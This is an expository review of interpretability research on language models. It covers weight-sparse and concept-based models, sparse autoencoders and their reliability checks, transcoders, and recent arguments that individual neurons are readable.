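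The model is transparent in a strong sense, because the researchers could say what its parts do and predict how it would behave on new inputs. But the readable model did not generalise better. Its method of counting brackets fails on long lists, and its readability only made this failure easier to find.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Some of this computation may be avoidable, since their training procedure leaves many neurons permanently inactive and better software could skip more multiplications by zero. However, they do not expect networks with scattered nonzero weights ever to be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones.

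For a model with a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. When Gao and colleagues instead made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. Making a model more readable therefore doesn't always worsen its performance, but the extra width needs more computation. They had not managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

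Even in these models, circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several neurons that also did other work. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may always be useful, or that their models were still too narrow. The three circuits they explained in full were among the simplest, and each took a researcher about a day.

Later work extends the analysis to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary Transformers. One of its test models is a sparse coding model from Gao and colleagues.

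A sparse model might also help to explain an ordinary one already in use. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. This approach could let people keep using an efficient model, but so far it has worked only in preliminary tests on small models.

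### Language models built around named concepts

A third approach is to train the model to express its predictions through concepts that people can name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studies language models with an additive module, in which each concept contributes separately to the next-token scores. A user can see which concepts raised a token's score, change one, and check the immediate effect on the output without retraining the model.

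The study measured how much this structure reduces performance across a thousandfold range of training compute. The interpretable models performed slightly worse than ordinary ones, and the gap stayed roughly constant as compute grew. Larger models also used their concepts more independently and in closer agreement with the concepts' human meanings. With SoLU before normalisation, by contrast, larger models lost more performance than smaller ones.

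Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model with eight billion parameters that can trace each token it generates to named concepts, to the preceding text and to its training data. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and places its performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Those models also differ from it in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept structure on performance. It does show that the approach can work in a model more than a hundred times larger than the sparse models, counting only their nonzero weights.

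A sum over concepts sacrifices much less than weight sparsity, perhaps partly because it requires less of the model. A weight-sparse Transformer has to carry out its whole computation with few connections. A sum over concepts explains how the model gets from its concepts to its output, but not how it arrived at those concepts, and earlier layers may still store many features in overlapping directions. The two approaches therefore provide different kinds of transparency, and their sacrifices are not directly comparable.

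### A variational regulariser for Transformers

All of these methods are based on the assumption that greater readability requires giving something up. In the thesis *Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, Fehr (2025) applies a VAE's prior and its limit on information to Transformers, and reports improvements in both interpretability and performance on unfamiliar data.

The number of vectors that attention reads from changes with the length of the input, so the single Gaussian of an ordinary VAE is unsuitable. Fehr instead treats the set of vectors as a mixture of distributions, with one component for each vector. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over such mixtures that doesn't fix the number of components in advance. Training with this prior limits the information in each vector and removes vectors the model doesn't need.

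When Fehr applied the method to several attention layers in a row, the model formed more abstract units from one layer to the next. Fehr tested interpretability by checking whether people could read the attention maps and whether probes could recover linguistic information from the vectors. The model was also more robust. In other experiments, Fehr added the regulariser to already-trained Transformers, which improved their performance on data from unfamiliar sources. Fine-tuning with the regulariser gave similar benefits on speech, text, graphs and images.

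These results are evidence that readability need not harm generalisation. They don't show that readability caused the improvement, since limiting information can reduce overfitting by itself, as it did in Alemi and colleagues' classifiers. The main tests on unfamiliar data also used different models from the interpretability tests.

Fehr did not set out to prevent superposition either. A model can use fewer vectors, each with less information, and still store features in overlapping directions within every vector. The experiments on unfamiliar data cover specific tasks such as summarisation, translation and classification. They don't show how the regulariser would affect the next-token loss of a large general-purpose language model, which is the measure on which SoLU and the concept-based models have their strongest evidence.

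## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features a Transformer uses?

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, no choice of axes can give each feature its own coordinate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gets around this by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary with many more entries than the layer has dimensions. It needs no labels and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers hope that the directions it learns are the features the model uses, but its training does not test whether they are.

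### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation vector h from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. Its encoder computes a code z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that code:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

The directions d₁ to dₙ form the dictionary, and U, b and c hold the other learned numbers. Each entry of z is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but whether a latent matches a feature of the model is the point in dispute. If every direction has length 1, training minimises

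loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero.

Suppose the dictionary has three directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0) for "French", d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for "dog" and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for "law". A French text about a dog has the activation d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The code (1, 1, 0) rebuilds it exactly, but so does (2, 2, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. Both codes have the same reconstruction error, but the entries add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty selects the first, which is correct.

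The penalty also makes the entries too small. With λ = 0.4, the code (0.6, 0.6, 0) has a reconstruction error of 0.16 and a penalty of 0.48, for a total of 0.64. The exact code has no error but a penalty of 0.8. The SAE would therefore represent both features at 60% of their true strength, a distortion known as shrinkage.

A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. With k = 2, the reconstruction error in the example is zero. With k = 1, even the best code fails to reconstruct three quarters of the activation's squared length. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, rather than the number for each token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

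### Sparsity against reconstruction

With fewer active latents, a person has less to interpret for each token, but the reconstruction usually gets worse. Researchers often report explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

A second measure is based on the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstructed activations replace the originals. Suppose the loss is normally 3.0, but rises to 3.2 with the reconstructed activations and to 11.0 with zeros in their place. The SAE then recovers 1 − 0.2/8 = 97.5% of the loss. If the baseline is average activations instead of zeros, and these give a loss of 7.0, the same SAE recovers only 95%. Scores from studies with different baselines are therefore not comparable.

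The two measures can disagree because activations may vary a lot along a direction without affecting the output. In an experiment by Braun and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation along that direction for tokens after the first barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used only two latents for the cluster.

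Using an SAE only to inspect activations does not reduce the language model's performance. Performance drops when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and an explanation made only of latents would require this replacement.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers first trained SAEs on small models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

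Many of the other latents had recognisable subjects. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Another responded to many kinds of programming error, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. For 82% of the latents in a random sample, no neuron in the earlier layers correlated with the latent above 0.3. Randomly sampled latents also scored higher than randomly sampled neurons on an automated test of interpretability.

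The evidence for such latents supports claims of different strengths. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, which can be reduced to four. The weakest claim is that a person can describe what the texts that activate a latent have in common. The second is that the latent reliably detects the concept, including in texts not used to write the description. The third is that changing the latent changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts. The strongest is that the latent is part of an account of the computation that correctly predicts the results of new interventions.

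Templeton and colleagues tested the third grade by clamping latents, or holding them at a chosen value while the model runs. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping the programming-error latent to a high value made the model produce an error message for correct code. Clamping it to a strongly negative value made the model respond to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the fault. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers. When they clamped it during a question about a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

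These results are hard to explain if the descriptions are arbitrary. But setting a latent to several times its normal maximum shows what its direction can make the model do, which may differ from what it does at ordinary strength. Setting an active latent to zero is a less extreme test. For the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the correct completion is "Sacramento". The five latents whose removal most reduced the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the correct completion was instead the team's biggest rival, removing the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

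This comes close to explaining a computation, because the latents match the steps a person would take. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. On other prompts, the most important latents concerned only the input or the output, or broad topics such as trivia.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training data. Under Templeton and colleagues' rough rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

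### Interpretability scores for random networks

Nobody can interpret millions of latents by hand, so researchers automate the task. One language model describes a latent based on texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in other texts. Accurate predictions give the latent a high interpretability score.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the two groups of SAEs had similar automated interpretability scores, so a high score alone does not show that an SAE has found features the model learned in training. Scores fell to near chance only in a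 control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

A random network produces interpretable latents because its input is already structured. If a layer's input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse code with different directions. An SAE might therefore find a latent for the token "dog" even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues use toy models to show that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, but they don't determine which effect matters more in Transformers.

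The latents still differed in a way that the scores didn't measure. In the trained models, each latent's strongest activations were spread over more kinds of token in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the random models, they stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

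Chess gives a clearer contrast because a board position has a definite list of properties. In a study by Karvonen and colleagues, described by Shi and colleagues, SAE latents from a chess-playing Transformer reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for a random Transformer. Linear probes, which learn from labelled positions, reached 0.98. The SAEs therefore recovered some, but not all, of the information the model had learned.

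### Dictionaries that stay near their random start

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first used synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right sparsity.

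Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

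Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. In one control, each dictionary direction had to stay within 37 degrees of its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and when a probe had to identify a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72). On a test that edits one fact about a subject while preserving others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

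The restricted dictionaries still had considerable room to learn. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Keeping the dictionary completely fixed allows a stricter comparison. A JumpReLU SAE with a fixed dictionary explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. With BatchTopK, fixed dictionaries scored 0.57–0.62 on the editing test, compared with about 0.72–0.74 for full training. But in one setting, they matched the fully trained SAE's score of 0.70 on the single-latent probe. With 73,728 latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

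Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs fail. A harder test by Makelov and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, supports this distinction. They changed a few latents in GPT-2 small to control which person the model named as the recipient of an object, and SAEs with fixed random dictionaries did markedly worse than trained ones. A readable description of a latent is therefore weak evidence of a learned feature, but editing latents in a specific, well-understood task can reveal one.

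### Latents that miss their concept

An SAE can represent a concept well and still fail to detect it. For example, suppose the perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ represent "the word begins with S" and "the word is 'short'". The second feature never occurs without the first. An SAE with one latent for each feature would activate both latents on "short", with a total sparsity penalty of 2λ.

The autoencoder can lower the penalty by changing the second latent's direction to w₁ + w₂ and turning the first latent off for "short". The reconstruction stays exact, and only one latent is active. If the new direction keeps its full length of 1.41 and the penalty is weighted by length, as in the loss that Templeton and colleagues used, the penalty is 1.41λ. The first latent's failure to activate on "short" is called absorption. A person who reads that latent's strongest examples will see only words beginning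 with S and won't notice that "short" is missing.

Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found feature absorption in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S was inactive on "short", and a latent for that word was active instead. Removing the latent for "short" greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. Across many SAEs, the average absorption rate on this spelling task reached about 35%. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest, cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in one comparison but explained two percentage points less variance.

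A larger dictionary can also split a concept into several latents. The smallest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Some splits may follow distinctions that the model makes, but others may only lower the SAE's loss. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two features and found that a dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best one with two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. Small dictionaries can instead merge features that often occur together.

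The random starting weights also affect which latents a dictionary learns. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents that differed only in their starting weights. For 94% of the latents in one, the other had a direction within about 45 degrees, which is a loose standard for a match. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information useful for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but together they occupied subspaces that did reappear, so in this case the model's information was stable even though its division into single directions was partly arbitrary.

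### Comparisons with simple probes

When someone already knows which concept to look for, a direction learned from labelled examples usually works better than an SAE latent. Shi and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in two Gemma models and found that linear probes detected concepts better than SAE latents did, as did the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that used SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression in four conditions that might have favoured SAEs: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs. On average, the SAE probes did worse in all four.

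Steering the model gave a similar ranking. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept presence, fluency and instruction-following, prompting scored 0.894, the difference of averages 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165. However, the low SAE score was partly due to the choice of latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose latents using labelled examples, SAE steering came close to a strong fine-tuning method but remained below prompting.

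Defenders reply that a probe can find only a concept someone has thought of. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) takes this view. Templeton and colleagues argue similarly that one dictionary provides millions of candidates, and that a few prompts are enough to find a relevant one. When they built probe directions from the same prompts, none had interpretable examples, and most failed to steer the model even where the SAE latent succeeded. This comparison favours SAEs when there are few labelled examples, whereas Wu and colleagues gave the probes a training set for each concept, so the two results can both be right.

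Marks and colleagues showed that discovering features with SAEs can be useful, using a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then examined the 67 SAE latents in Pythia-70M that most affected the classifier and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group the classifier had served worst rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off the same number of random latents had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose from 18% to 50%.

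The experiment shows that feature descriptions can be accurate enough to guide useful edits. It doesn't show that SAEs can reveal cues that nobody expected, because the person already knew that gender was the unwanted cue. Nobody has yet measured how often SAEs find important concepts that people had not thought to test for.

Successful control can still have side effects. Cassano and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to remove concepts from image generators. The latents located the concepts correctly, but the edits often pushed activations outside their normal range, and 43–61% of the resulting images had visible defects, compared with 1–2% of images from the original generators.

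### Transcoders and the unexplained remainder

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a related network that takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through a sparse code. It replaces the layer's dense computation with one that is easier to trace.

If a latent in one transcoder has the value zᵢ and writes along the direction dᵢ, and a latent in a later transcoder reads along uⱼ, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

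zᵢ · (dᵢ · uⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the text. If zᵢ is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, the first latent adds 0.6 to the second latent's input. Researchers can link many such contributions into a graph of how the model reached an output.

However, the graph describes the transcoders, and it matches the model only as far as the transcoders imitate the model's layers. The method also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to a particular token. Researchers add error terms to cover what the transcoders miss, which makes the combined system reproduce the original model exactly on a given prompt. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is correct, because the error terms would absorb any difference.

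Ameisen and colleagues studied an 18-layer model using transcoders that could write to several layers at once, but 39% of the weighted influence from input to output still passed through error terms. Anthropic researchers who built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both figures come from Shi and colleagues' survey.

Larger dictionaries reduce the unexplained variance slowly. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317, where n is the number of latents. According to this formula, going from 16,000 latents to a million lowers the share from about 31% to 22%, and no dictionary of this kind could go below 19%. The limit is an extrapolation, and other methods might avoid it. A linear function of the original activation can predict part of the reconstruction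 error, so the error is not just noise. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error terms from their model, its performance collapsed.

Descriptions also give little information about which latents cause an output. In a preliminary Anthropic experiment from May 2026, a language model had to choose which of several similar latents would steer a prompt. Its ranking error was 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each latent, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The error fell to 0.381 when the input also included the later latents each one affected. Connections between latents therefore add information, but the resulting explanations still predict the effects of interventions poorly.

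Sparse autoencoders have so far reached the highest grade, explaining the computation, only for parts of selected examples. The evidence that their features can be used to control a model's behaviour is much stronger, because clamping and SHIFT both changed behaviour in the predicted direction.

### Concepts on circles and curves

Each latent adds one direction at a variable strength, so a single latent can represent only a feature that varies along a line. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and the months of the year around a similar circle.

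A circle is a good way to represent the days of the week because, if the days are evenly spaced, "two days later" is a rotation of 103 degrees from any starting day. A sparse autoencoder could describe every point on the circle with four dictionary directions at right angles, but a day at 51 degrees would need two latents, with values of 0.62 and 0.78. These add up to 1.40, while a single latent pointing at that day would need a value of only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a separate latent for each day. A person could easily label these latents "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, but no single latent would show the order of the days or the rotation.

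It is less certain whether models calculate with these circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, swapping only the circular part of the activation between prompts had most of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Engels and colleagues conclude that the circle carries enough information for the task, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model rotates the circle to calculate the answer. GPT-2 small had clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. Prieto and colleagues (2026) showed that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features can produce a similar circle, so the shape alone doesn't prove that the model has a two-dimensional feature.

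Bhalla and colleagues (2026) examined how five types of SAE represent such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B. The SAEs spread each shape over many more latents than it had dimensions. When representing calendar years, for example, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. To recover the whole shapes, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by how often they were active together. This separated days, colours and temperatures, whereas grouping latents by similarity of direction had not.

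Fel and colleagues (2026) changed the dictionary so that its units are small groups of directions, called blocks. Their block-sparse method limits the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions. One two-dimensional block could hold the whole circle of days, and a position inside it would identify the day. The method found such blocks in vision and image-generation models, and the researchers could steer a generator by moving within a block. Shi and colleagues list no test of the method on a language model. A block is also harder to interpret than a single direction, because the reader has to interpret both the subspace and the position inside it.

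### Combining SAEs with VAEs

A standard SAE gives each activation one exact code, and nothing in its loss makes nearby codes decode to valid activations. A VAE adds noise and a prior for that purpose. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies the vSAE, a hybrid that combines TopK selection with the VAE's random sampling and a KL term weighted by β. It also cites Lu and colleagues (2025), who report that their hybrid, VAEase, produces sparser codes than SAEs or VAEs of equal capacity.

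In a hybrid of a VAE and a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE), the standard Gaussian prior favours latents that vary on every input, but a sparse code needs most of them to be exactly zero, so the TopK step has to supply the zeros. The noise also can't align the axes as it does in an ordinary VAE, because the dictionary has more directions than dimensions and they can't all be perpendicular. At most, the few directions active on one input could be. A sparser code is easier to inspect, but to show that a hybrid finds the features the Transformer uses, researchers would have to compare it with random networks and fixed dictionaries, as they have done for ordinary SAEs.

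## How readable are a Transformer's own neurons?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they assume that nobody can read a network's neurons directly. A well-known example is InceptionV1, an early image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to read. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That year, OpenAI researchers counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their loosest measure.

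Nick Cammarata worked on both the image classifier and the OpenAI project, and later joined the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence and that most neurons are readable as they are. Three other studies from 2026 support parts of this claim. Unlike most earlier work, these studies examine positive and negative activations separately, and they examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's computation.

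### Signs and output vectors

Many current language models use gated neurons. Such a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a gate g and a value u, and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where the vector w is the same for every input.

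When the gate is open, the sign of u determines the sign of the activation. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. With g = 3 and u = −2, it is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the vector it adds when u = 2. The two signs can occur in unrelated texts, so Cammarata counts each as its own unit, called a pole. A ReLU neuron has only one pole because its activation is never negative. If a researcher collects the texts where a gated neuron's activation is largest in magnitude, the list may mix texts from two poles that are each easy to describe.

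It is also hard to infer a neuron's effect from the texts that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a prompt about password-cracking software and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron raises the score of "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs does not mention John.

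Because w is fixed, a neuron can add two unrelated concepts at the same time only if w is itself a mixture of them, such as "John" plus "basketball". Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read the output vectors with the J-lens (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), which estimates which words a vector inside the model would lead the model to produce.

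The 1% figure is only as reliable as the J-lens, which averages the model's slopes over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average. The J-lens could also miss a second concept that no single word expresses. Still, the John example shows that a neuron can look polysemantic from its inputs yet have a single, simple output.

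### Circuits made of neurons

If features were spread over many neurons, a circuit made of neurons should need far more parts than one made of SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this prediction in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder prompts put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, Arora and colleagues chose the neurons using 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 other pairs.

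They scored each circuit by the margin m, the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

Here m(model) is the intact model's margin, m(circuit) is the margin when every neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and m(none) is the margin when all neurons are fixed this way. If these margins are 4, 3.8 and 0, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit's neurons instead of the others. It should be close to zero, since the model should fail without the circuit.

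A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Circuits built from SAE latents were about as small.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, they counted the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of the layer's neurons. A single active neuron can change all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, so it can look like thousands of small changes. In the experiments of Arora and colleagues, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

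The second reason was the method for ranking neurons by importance. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's effect over a series of steps between two prompts. With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents did. A newer method, RelP, closed the gap. It replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that matches it on the given prompt, then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by its slope. Arora and colleagues used the linear version only to choose neurons and ran all the final tests on the original model.

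The parts of a small circuit can still be unreadable, so the researchers also studied how Llama answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had used transcoders to find the same six categories in a different model. Suppressing the Texas group made Llama name the capitals of other states, but changing the states group did not alter its top answer. For most of a set of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

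These are specific predictions about interventions, and they held for five of the six groups. But people chose the 23 neurons for their readable descriptions, and 234 others also mattered. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. However, a neuron circuit avoids the kind of reconstruction error that limits SAEs and transcoders, because it needs no second network.

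Shone and Dunlap found a similar pattern for facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Individual neurons can therefore be readable even when many of them contribute to the same fact.

Neurons also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE latents tend to underperform probes. When used to steer a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

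### How many jobs does a neuron have?

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines, and one for Donald Trump that also responds to MAGA hats. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, in which a neuron repeatedly extends from what it already detects to something closely related.

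Watching a neuron grow during training is better evidence of a connection between its topics than finding the connection afterwards, because people can find something in common between almost any two topics. The earlier study of BERT, in which random directions had coherent themes about as often as neurons did, shows how easily this happens. Cammarata also warns against treating the 90% as precise. It changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with decisions such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing.

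Recursive generalisation also makes "one main job" less informative than it sounds. Someone who knew only that the neuron detects "diy" would not necessarily predict its response to "do it yourself", and someone who had watched it detect "iy" would not predict its response to either phrase. A more direct test of transparency is therefore needed.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports several such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each MLP layer in this model also has a shared expert, which processes every token.

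They first checked how much the weak activations matter. For each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The language model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations in the top 3% or the bottom 3% of their range. This addresses a doubt left by the SoLU experiments, where weak activations seemed to carry unrelated information that raters had missed. In Qwen, weak activations may still be hard to read, but the model depends on them much less.

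Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes by the neuron's role in the circuit, judged by which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare "tornado" mode. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

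Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A separate model received only the description and had to predict the neuron's behaviour:

- It could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely resembles the neuron's subject. It would be harder to separate the "Colorado" passages from passages about Utah.
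- It also simulated the neuron's activation token by token. When Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and put the simulated values in its place, they recovered 73% of the damage that a replacement could at best repair. This applies to strong activations only.
- It could write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most demanding because an imprecise description would give the wrong strengths and leave the damage unrepaired. These descriptions go well beyond the automated labels that sparse autoencoders also produce for random networks, but each covers only one neuron.

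### The image classifier and the cost of readability

Cammarata's reinterpretation of the vision evidence bears on whether a network must perform worse to be readable. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share. If so, a single description covers both, and the neuron should also respond to V shapes in other objects.

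The second classic example was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to feed into several dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found it in 2019, originally thought that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this type.

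This removes an influential example of superposition, but other evidence for it remains. The toy model still shows that a network can learn to store features in shared dimensions when those features are rare, and the weight-sparse Transformers of Gao and colleagues spread some concepts over several neurons that also had other functions.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable, which made it the hardest part of the network to explain. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, which engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

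When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were messy again, although even the least readable neurons had expanded to cover related subjects rather than random ones. Better tools alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two versions, which seems to come from the architecture.

Superposition predicts that a smaller network should pack more unrelated features into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons. For instance, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. Shrinking these networks seems to have made their neurons less specific without making them mix unrelated subjects.

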